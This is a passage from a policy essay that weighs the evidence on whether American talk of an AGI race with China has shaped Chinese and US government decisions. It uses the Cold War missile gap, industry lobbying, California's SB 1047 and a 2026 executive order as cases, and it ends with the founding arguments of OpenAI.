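A state racing to AGI in the way Americans imagine would need to gather an enormous amount of compute in one place. Transformer's 2026 article reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to do so. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, nobody in China in early 2025 was building clusters of 100,000 chips like the American ones.

The Believer says that Chinese companies would build such clusters if US export controls had not cut them off from the best chips. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of that size, but scattered them among small sites that often stood partly idle. If that estimate is right, a lack of conviction at least partly explains why China didn't build the clusters, though it doesn't explain everything. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*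 (2026) estimates that Chinese companies and the Chinese military now have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. These buyers clearly want better chips than they can get legally, but they could want them to serve customers as easily as to build AGI.

The spending figures in ChinaTalk's debate, which date from early 2025, show how unequal the contest was.

| Investor or project | Billion US dollars a year |
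|---|---:|
| Bank of China, five-year AI programme | 28 |
| Alibaba, three-year cloud and AI programme | 17.5 |
| Stargate, American data-centre project (intended) | 100 |
| Amazon, 2024 | 77.8 |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Google, 2024 | 52.6 |

Alibaba's programme was the largest AI infrastructure investment a private Chinese company had ever made, but it came to about a twelfth of what the three American companies together had spent the year before. The gap among start-ups was similar. Transformer reports that Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

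These sums are better evidence of China's means than of its motives, since a poor country can race with everything it has. What the money was for is better evidence of motive. The Bank of China programme covers chips, data and algorithms, but also robots, low-altitude aviation, biomanufacturing and new materials. The bank's chairman did name computing centres in eight designated hubs as a priority, which is the Believer's best point about the fund. Still, spreading money across the whole economy is what one would expect from a government that wanted AI adopted.

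### What officials and executives said

The heads of several Chinese AI companies say openly that they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek says, "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, has spoken of researching superintelligence and aiming to lead the world. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI the company's "ultimate goal". Others are less keen. Robin Li of Baidu, for example, has said that the best current systems are far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there.

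So at least some Chinese companies were trying to build AGI by early 2025, and Americans did not invent the whole idea. But a company can seek AGI without racing to it, since a race requires fear of a rival. Wu argues that the motive is commercial. Wages make up about half of the world's GDP, he says, so a system that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Some of the talk is also marketing. Qian reports in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that a bar in Shanghai has called itself the "AGI Bar" and jokes that it is all about bubbles.

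Chinese officials have sounded much less keen on a race. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the party's science and technology commission, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". In December 2025, *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki 2025) reported the view of an expert from a leading Chinese university that the big companies were pursuing AGI but that this goal was not driving party policy. Kulacki does not name the expert and works for an organisation that favours cooperation with China, so this is modest evidence.

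There are exceptions. Gao Wen, a scientist who runs a state laboratory and once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Two months later Zheng Nanning, a professor, briefed the Politburo at a meeting Xi chaired. Qian treats that briefing as the most direct sign that scientists who want AGI are gaining influence with China's top leaders.

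Officials' reassurances are weak evidence, as the Believer points out, because a government that was racing would have good reason to hide it. Their actions are better evidence. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and license it for the public. The regulators accepted that delay for the sake of control, even though it set back a leading Chinese company just when American companies were pulling ahead.

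### The evidence for a race

The most serious objection to the sceptics is that they may be looking for the wrong signs. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* calls general AI a "key strategic goal" of intense research in both countries and recommends closer scrutiny of Chinese work. If Chinese researchers are trying other routes to AGI, an analyst who counts giant data centres could miss them.

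Qian gives two examples of work that Silicon Valley would recognise at once. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published research on a system that feeds records of its own activity back into training, and said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, a company with a reputation for caring only about products, said AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither organisation presented its work as a step towards self-improving AI. Companies automate programming because it is useful, whatever they think about AGI.

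Qian concludes that mentions of AGI in plans and speeches are a poor measure of how hard China is pushing at the frontier. Neither the half-sentence on AGI in the 2026 plan nor the lack of any mention in the AI+ initiative is therefore good evidence of China's effort. Qian nevertheless describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but doesn't believe AGI is close enough to reorganise policy around.

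China's armed forces are competing. According to Janes, the defence publisher, the 2026 plan prioritises what Chinese strategists call "intelligentised" warfare, which involves AI, unmanned systems and networked information. Alexandr Wang told a US House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The company figures above suggest otherwise, although they leave out military budgets, and Wang's company was selling AI to the Pentagon. Drones and targeting software are part of the military contest, and they are weak evidence of whether China was racing to build AGI.

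In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. This looks more like racing, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a racer to try to slow its competitors, and the controls might be meant to do that. But the details in AsiaOne's report that month, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, make that purpose doubtful. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and gave preventing misuse as one of its aims.

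The draft controls are better evidence that Beijing now treats AI as a strategic asset. They also weaken one reason Rendall and colleagues give for doubting that a race exists, which is the absence of nuclear-style secrecy and technology controls. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns, and this weakens the same reason.

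### How close are the models?

Chinese models have been catching up, and headlines often present this as proof of a race. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. The Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks.

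The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire calls it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) anywhere. Moonshot says it is comparable to the best American models.

A gap of 3 per cent is hard to interpret. If two models both answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores will be close even if one is far better at harder work, and a difference in scores cannot be converted into a lead in months. More importantly, the gap is evidence of what Chinese companies can do, not of why they do it. A company selling to ordinary customers has reason to match its competitors even if it isn't trying to build AGI.

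Moonshot's decision to give Kimi K3 away is more informative. An organisation that thought it was close to AGI, and expected AGI to bring decisive power, would have strong reasons to keep its best model secret. But open release makes sense for a company that wants developers everywhere to build on its products. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the Chinese government also gains goodwill abroad from open models, so they expect official support to continue.

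Recent observers tend to describe the United States and China as rivals with different goals. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, writes that Chinese officials want widespread AI use at home that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes other kinds of progress that Chinese developers are pursuing, which its author, Kyle Chan, lists in Transformer as efficiency, adoption and integration with the physical world. Race language is hard to avoid even for writers who are correcting it. These writers still talk of "races" and, in VandeHei's case, of a "war for AI supremacy".

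### Has China changed since 2024?

Judging by this record, nobody has produced good evidence that the Chinese state was racing to build AGI in 2017, or in 2024, when a US congressional commission called for a crash programme to reach it first. A secret project is possible, but one on the American model would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide. The broader claim, that China wanted to lead the world in AI, was true from the start, so only the claim about AGI meets Merton's first condition. A politician who says only that "we are in an AI race with China" could mean either claim.

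If race talk drew China into a race, China's behaviour should have changed after the talk grew louder, and in some ways it did. The Bank of China and Alibaba announced their programmes in early 2025. By October, NBC News was reporting that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite that report as a possible exception to their view that China is not publicly trying to reach it first. The AGI wording in the five-year plan and the draft export controls followed in 2026.

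Each of these has at least one other plausible cause. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave Chinese investors and officials a reason for confidence unrelated to American speeches. Allen Zhu, a Chinese investor who had called believers in AGI delusional, said a year later that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. Qian traces the five-year plan's wording to Chinese scientists who had been using similar language since 2024. Trivium China notes that AI agents also appeared in the plan only months after they became popular, which suggests that the drafters were following the technology closely. The Politburo had used the disputed phrase in 2023, before American talk of an AGI race peaked.

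American policy is another possible cause. Kulacki argues that decades of US technology restrictions have pushed China towards self-reliance and may have sped up its progress, and that the same cycle seems to be repeating with AI. The 2026 plan has a whole section on technological self-reliance, according to Trivium. This looks like a reaction to the loss of American chips, which would have hurt Chinese companies whatever Americans had said about AGI. Race talk may have helped bring about the chip controls, but if so, it affected China by changing American policy, not by persuading Chinese officials that they were in a race.

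The change that would best fit the prediction is a central project that gathered compute and talent and that Chinese leaders justified by the danger of American AGI. ChinaTalk named concentrated resources and a change of tone in public statements as signs to watch for. No such concentration has appeared. The tone has begun to change, but not simply towards rivalry. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that two months earlier Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence".

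The Qiushi article does not call for a slowdown, and some readers think it expresses the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Meanwhile, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may be adopting the American goal without the belief in superintelligence that makes coming second seem fatal.

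## What evidence is there that race talk changes what governments do?

American talk of an AI race included predictions of a Chinese crash programme, but the Chinese government has not so far responded with one. The US government is a better place to look for an effect, because its officials constantly hear the race narrative and make many of their decisions in public. However, they also cite China when defending things they would have done anyway, so citing it does not show that race talk changed a decision.

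A government decision is good evidence for the critics if somebody used the race narrative beforehand, the decision-makers gave the race as a reason, and their other motives don't explain the decision equally well. Plenty of decisions meet the first two conditions, but the third is much harder to meet. If a company warns that a safety bill would help China and the bill then fails, the cause may have been the warning, the company's donations or its threat to move elsewhere.

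Officials who have already made up their minds and then bring up China are using the race as a pretext. The words can still do harm, since a politician who could find no respectable excuse might have to back down. So it helps to ask, for each case, what would probably have happened if nobody had mentioned a race.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The best-documented precedent is a Cold War missile race in which the Soviet Union was far behind the United States. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to another continent. A month later a presidential panel finished the Gaither Report, a secret review of American defences whose alarming contents soon became public. By 1959 many Americans believed there was a "missile gap", a dangerous and growing Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).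 The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes a speech in which John F. Kennedy, then a senator, said, "We are losing the satellite missile race with the Soviet Union."

The forecasts behind this belief came from professionals with access to secret intelligence. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a top-secret memorandum from May 1961, lists what the American agencies had predicted a year earlier.

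| Agency | Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 | By mid-1963 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number in 1961 at four. Even the lowest forecast was about twelve times too high, and the highest came from the service that would operate most of the American missiles built in response. In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, a new *National Intelligence Estimate* (since released by the State Department's Office of the Historian) cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers.

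Meanwhile, within months of becoming president in January 1961, Kennedy asked Congress for more submarines carrying Polaris missiles and more capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines.

The myth of a missile gap does not fully explain the build-up. Kennedy's predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, had started both missile programmes, and the Soviet Union really was developing ICBMs. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters as early as February 1961 that there was no gap. The United States installed most of the missiles after that, so a sincere fear of being behind cannot account for all of them.

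Domestic politics explains some of the rest. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* observes that exaggerating the Soviet lead suited the Democrats who wanted to be president in 1960. Day rejects the common story that Kennedy was not told the truth until he took office, which makes the gap look partly like a campaign tactic. But politicians can still be bound by promises they make to win votes. In a secretly taped conversation with Kennedy, McNamara later complained about a myth that had done "great harm".

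Moscow's response matters most for a self-fulfilling prophecy. In March 1963 American intelligence thought Soviet leaders were not trying to match the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons. But they were "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority" and would look for other ways to offset the American lead, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22*. They had already tried one in 1962 by shipping shorter-range missiles to Cuba, a gamble many historians attribute partly to the Soviet shortage of ICBMs.

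A later estimate in the records of the Office of the Historian expected 205 to 235 Soviet launchers in mid-1964 and 250 to 350 a year later. The Soviet force had therefore reached the size that the US Air Force had predicted for 1961 about three years late, and it overtook the American force around 1970. By then each country was plainly reacting to the other. It is uncertain how much of this the original myth caused, because the Soviet Union would surely have built ICBMs anyway. The myth probably made the American force larger and the Soviet response faster.

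The missile gap shows that a false belief about a rival can spread through a well-informed government, help to win an election and become tied to real weapons programmes. It also shows that a correction may come too late, because the contracts and promises already existed by 1961. AI differs in two important ways. Kennedy claimed that the United States was behind, while Trump says that it is ahead and must stay there, which is harder to refute. Satellites could also settle the argument about missiles by counting launchers, but they can't show whether a rival intends to build AGI.

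### What the technology companies wanted

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, makes the fullest case that companies have played a part in the AI story like the Air Force's. It traces the narrative from 2017 onwards and compares what companies said about China with what they wanted from the government, including export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The Transformer article, which is based on this research, draws on advertisements, congressional testimony, industry papers, submissions to government and the views of China specialists.

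Companies have used the same race story to ask for very different things. Zuckerberg wanted lighter rules, while Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software to the armed forces, used it to argue for more Pentagon spending on AI. The Defense Department's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts during this period, with Palantir's worth up to $10 billion. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the Trump administration mentions China more than 30 times and gives beating it as a reason for more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.

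Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is a strong causal claim, but it is one person's impression. The budget figures don't establish that race talk increased spending either. In the middle of those three years, ChatGPT appeared and a war in Ukraine showed what cheap drones could do. The defence department would probably have asked for more money even without any talk of an AI race.

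This research is convincing about who promoted the narrative and what they stood to gain, but weaker on whether governments acted because of it. Showing that would require cases in which a company made the same request without mentioning China and was less successful.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law article that introduced the term "Regulation Sacrifice", Gilad Abiri of Peking University accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are competing, and asks whether giving up regulation would make either safer. Giving up regulation would make sense only if a lead in AI lasted, rules seriously slowed companies down, and being ahead without safeguards brought more security than danger.

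Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country might give up a permanent protection for an advantage that disappears within a year. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated AI would give adversaries tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The claim about companies is less secure, because the evidence on rules and innovation comes largely from environmental law, where the costs and the pace of change are different.

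Abiri thinks governments keep accepting this bad bargain because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. Those interests would remain even if people stopped calling AI development a race.

Abiri's account of China raises the same problem. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service before release but kept requirements for security assessments and "core socialist values". He presents this as a Chinese version of the same bargain. But a government that wanted a new industry to grow would have dropped the licences whatever the Americans were doing.

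*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found what it calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are doing the country's work and spreading its values. One speaker warned senators against copying China's rules. Opponents of regulation can therefore say either that America will lose to China if it regulates or that it will come to resemble China. Because they can make an argument about China whether or not China regulates AI, that argument is probably not what made them oppose regulation.

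### California's safety bill

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Transformer describes it as the first such proposal in the United States. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their state Assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

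The race narrative clearly came before the decision here, but it did not persuade its immediate audience. The Assembly passed the bill by a wide margin in August 2024, as the state Senate had done. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how risky their uses were, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

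Newsom may have had reasons he didn't state. He was also worried about California's own AI industry, and a governor whose state has most of the country's leading AI companies has reason to listen to them regardless of competition with China. A company that moved an office to Texas would hurt California without changing America's position against China. Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill even if nobody had mentioned China.

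A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The China argument was, if anything, more prominent in 2025 than in 2024. Companies objected less to this law because it required less of them, as one would expect if cost was the real issue. Companies did use race talk against SB 1047, but there is little evidence that it decided the outcome.

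### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 looks like a much better case, with race talk present before, during and after the decision. The plan's title begins with "Winning the Race" and its opening line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It recommends removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the armed forces.

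The order of events gives the critics less support. Republicans had already promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks then said that R1 proved Trump had been right. In this case, the evidence about China was used to defend the decision but did not cause it.

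Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered officials to write a plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Companies sent in their suggestions in March. OpenAI and Google both wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, and both linked this to national security. The final plan moved in that direction, so their lobbying may have worked on this issue. OpenAI had also invoked China in asking for looser copyright rules, but the plan contained nothing on copyright.

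The clearest test of the race argument came in Congress, and the argument failed. Abiri recounts that supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The House passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a much larger bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Many senators who routinely talk about beating China evidently cared more about their states' right to make laws, or about children's safety online, than about any advantage the ban might give the United States over China.

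After the race argument failed to convince Congress, the administration tried again in December, when Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Lawfare's *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order* discussed the order alongside a split between the party's Silicon Valley wing and its populists. The administration's persistence suggests that it has motives for deregulating that don't depend on the race argument.

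The race language in the plan may still have affected what the administration is willing to do later. *The AI Action Plan Has Good Marginal Proposals But Terrible Rhetoric*, a LessWrong post, praises many of the concrete measures as better than people had feared. One reader doubted in reply that officials would slow down if they needed to, given the parts about speeding up AI and blocking state laws. It is awkward to stop when the plan defines success as winning, and Trump's refusal of a slowdown in September 2026 fits that worry, though we can't tell from it whether the plan was the reason.

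### The executive order that came back

The closest thing to a natural experiment came in May and June 2026, when an order failed after a last-minute appeal to the race with China and then returned in a slightly different form.

The order grew out of alarm about Mythos, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access because it was so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. The draft told federal agencies to strengthen their defences and invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models up to 90 days before other trusted partners received them. Participation was voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out any licensing scheme. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) considered it about as modest as a federal measure on frontier AI could be.

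Trump was due to sign it on 21 May at a ceremony with technology executives. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the guests were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead".

Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, had telephoned Trump that morning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks had indicated earlier in the week that he would not oppose the testing scheme. He now warned that it would work as a licensing regime in practice and slow the release of models, and that a future administration could make it compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that he reportedly also warned of handing China the lead. Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies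 build competing models, called Trump as well. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the scheme.

This case meets the first two conditions better than any other, since people close to the decision made the race argument shortly beforehand and the president repeated it as his reason. But there are several other explanations. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Nextgov heard that several chief executives could not attend the signing (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). Officials had also been quarrelling over which department should be in charge. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* attributes the campaign's success to sympathetic staff at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, who presumably needed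 little convincing.

Trump signed the order twelve days later. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) keeps the voluntary testing, the classified benchmarks for deciding which models count, and the promise not to create a licensing requirement. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the earlier draft nearly identical. The main change was to cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30.

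People disagreed about who had won. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shorter window the industry's "latest victory". Sean Cooksey, a former lawyer for Vice President Vance, said in a note from the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that Sacks had won a delay but lost overall, because Trump had signed practically the same document. Some in the industry had wanted a window of only 14 days.

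Even if the race argument was the only cause of both changes, then, it shortened a voluntary review by 60 days and delayed the order by twelve. That is a real effect, since government testers will find less in one month of examining a dangerous model than in three. But China was no further behind on 2 June than on 21 May, and Trump signed anyway, so the race cannot have ruled out government access altogether.

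We can't infer the motive from the shorter window, because a company that has to wait three months to sell its product loses money whether its competitors are Chinese or American. Trump's dislike of regulation and the companies' interest in selling sooner would probably have been enough to weaken the order. At most, race talk gave people who already wanted a weaker order an argument that the president liked and could repeat in public.

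### When officials talk of winning and do something else

If belief in a race determined policy, we would expect the United States to keep its best chips away from China. The export controls of October 2022 fit that expectation, but the Trump administration's decisions fit it less well. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to satisfy the earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July, about a week before publishing a plan called "Winning the Race". In December, the same week Trump signed his order against state AI laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a share of the revenue.

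Someone who believes in the race could defend these sales by defining victory as market share, as Sacks does. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a broader change in aim, from protecting an American advantage in chips to using it to make money and gain influence abroad. At an Axios conference in September 2025, officials and executives agreed that the United States had to win but were deeply divided over chips and regulation. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, told Axios that the country needed a "metric for winning". Wanting to win doesn't determine which policy to choose if nobody has decided what winning means.

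Fear of foreign rivals can also lead the government to restrain American companies. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that said it created no licensing requirement, his administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare calls this the first time the government had enforced such controls on access to an AI model. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes it as the licensing regime that the order had disclaimed. The models returned on 1 July, after almost three weeks.

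The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that the race narrative pushes American companies to stay ahead, but also ties digital technology to national security, which encourages officials to keep foreigners out and to review what American developers do. Once people accept that a model is a strategic asset, they may want to treat it like others, which governments usually control. Democrats have also used the narrative to argue for regulation. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, launched a proposal for AI rules by warning that the Chinese Communist Party might otherwise write them.

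Race talk may well make governments care more about AI, spend more on it and think of it as a security matter. But it does not seem to reliably make them less cautious, which is the effect most of its critics worry about.

### Attempts to measure the effect

Researchers have had more success measuring how often people talk about a race than measuring the effects of that talk. *Mainframes* (2020), by Imbrie, Dunham and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period. It found that the number of articles describing AI as a competition was growing, but their share of all AI coverage was shrinking.

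This count corrects the impression that everyone was talking about a race by 2020, but it is weak evidence about influence. Newspapers were publishing far more about AI in general, and a few officials who read the articles about competition could matter more than millions of readers who saw the rest. The count also ends before the export controls, ChatGPT and the Action Plan.

*How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) compares the United States, China and the European Union, and concludes that their different national stories lead to clashing policies and make cooperation harder. The paper studies pairs of governments as cases, which can show that a country's story fits its policies. But a government usually chooses both, so the fit doesn't show whether the story causes the policy or only explains it to the public.

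A survey experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers would describe a safety-testing law to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them that China was racing ahead. The difference in support for the law would measure the effect of that added statement. No published experiment seems to have done exactly this for AI regulation or spending, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In the closest attempt to test this, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults to see how different messages about an arms race with China affected support for military investment and for cooperation. But they first told every participant that analysts believed an AI arms race was starting, so the experiment compared ways of responding to a race and could not show what happens when people hear about one for the first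 time.

Ordinary polling suggests that the race argument has not turned voters against oversight. The day after the cancelled signing, the Future of Life Institute released a survey of Republican voters. Kahn reports that 79 per cent wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, and a question that mentions threats to national security encourages people to say yes. The survey is still some evidence, because a decade of warnings about China should have reached Republican voters most easily.

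Public opinion may be the wrong thing to measure. The 2026 order changed after a handful of phone calls, which no survey of voters would have predicted. An experiment on congressional staff would be more informative, though staff are harder to recruit and may guess what the researchers are looking for.

### What people in China say

American race talk might also weaken the position of people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. At one meeting, according to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

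If an official in Beijing proposes delaying a Chinese model for testing, colleagues can point to an American government document and ask why China should slow down for a country that says it wants to dominate. Andreessen Horowitz used its website to make the same argument in California, with the countries reversed. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

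The United States has a similar problem. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Such accusations give scientists in either country a reason to avoid similar events.

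These reports deserve some weight, because people who argue for safety in China are well placed to know what makes it difficult. But the evidence is thin. The Shanghai remark is one unnamed person's opinion, reported by someone who already doubted the race framing. Neither Sacks nor Ng names a Chinese safety rule that failed because of that framing. Chinese safety advocates may also have an interest in blaming American language for resistance that comes from their own companies and ministries.

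American threats have not simply made China's public behaviour more reckless either. At the same Shanghai conference, the Chinese government proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI, and by the following year the two countries had agreed to hold their dialogue on superintelligence. China may have made the proposal partly to look more responsible than Washington. If so, American race talk gave Beijing a diplomatic reason to speak up for safety while making the case for safety harder to win at home.

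## Did safety advocates use the race to justify building frontier models?

When officials cite the race with China, they have often already decided what they want. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited a race earlier than that, as a reason for their companies to exist. They thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they set out to build it partly because they expected somebody less careful to build it otherwise. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

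- Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
- It matters who builds it first.
- A careful developer at the frontier will do better than the others and can influence them.
- Therefore careful people should build it.

The first premise is easier to defend if it leaves out the date. Even if somebody would have built AGI by 2060 anyway, a new company that brings the date forward to 2030 has deprived the world of thirty years of preparation, and the fact that AGI was coming eventually doesn't excuse that.

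Whether the second premise holds depends on what people are afraid of. Those who fear a dictator with a superintelligence have good reason to care who owns it. For those who fear that nobody will be able to control it, a well-meaning owner helps only if some extra care would be enough to keep it under control. Anyone who thinks the control problem is far from solved should want nobody to win the race.

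*Racing to the Precipice* (2016) raises a difficulty for the third premise. In its model, caution slows a team down, so a careful company can stay in front only if it is more capable than its rivals. Otherwise it has to give up some of the caution that was its reason for joining the race.

### When everyone reasons this way

The argument also leaves out how joining the race affects the other developers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company is building powerful AI with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a group of researchers believes it could do the same work with a 10 per cent risk. If the group starts its own company, it has an even chance of finishing first, but the competition makes both companies hurry, which adds 3 percentage points to the risk from each. The researchers therefore expect a risk of 13 per cent if they win and 23 per cent if they lose, or 18 per cent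 on average. They start the company because 18 per cent is lower than the original 20.

A second group distrusts both companies. It puts the risk from each at 23 per cent and thinks its own would be 13 per cent. A third competitor would add another 3 points to each figure, so the group expects a risk of 16 per cent if it wins and 26 per cent if either of the others does. If all three are equally likely to win, the average risk is about 22.7 per cent, slightly lower than 23, so this group joins too.

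If both groups were wrong to think they were safer than the first company, the risk is now 26 per cent. Both were trying to reduce the risk and did their arithmetic correctly, but together they raised it by 6 points.

In this example, joining helps only if the newcomer's chance of winning times its safety advantage exceeds the risk added by the extra competition. Founders are badly placed to judge their own safety advantage, because people who doubt they would be more careful than Google don't start a company to compete with it. The best reply is that a newcomer might also make its competitors safer. If its good example lowered everyone's risk by 3 points, that would cancel the risk from the extra competition.

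Some critics on the forum LessWrong reject this kind of calculation. They have argued that nobody may commit a murder just because another murderer is on the way, and that the same goes for building something that might kill everyone. Defenders answer that the comparison fails, because refusing to murder someone normally leaves the victim alive, while the other AI companies would carry on if one withdrew. The critics doubt that the others would carry on. They think that if a leading company shut down for fear of causing human extinction, which none has done, the public and its competitors' staff would take notice.

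### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Sam Altman made almost exactly this argument in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles correspondence from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and from OpenAI's blog.

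Altman wrote about being careful in later emails. In June he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to an email OpenAI has published.

The feared rival was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind was already familiar with concerns about AI risk. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who shared those concerns and later invested in Anthropic. Musk was still alarmed, and wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, two of his co-founders recalled his concern that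 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

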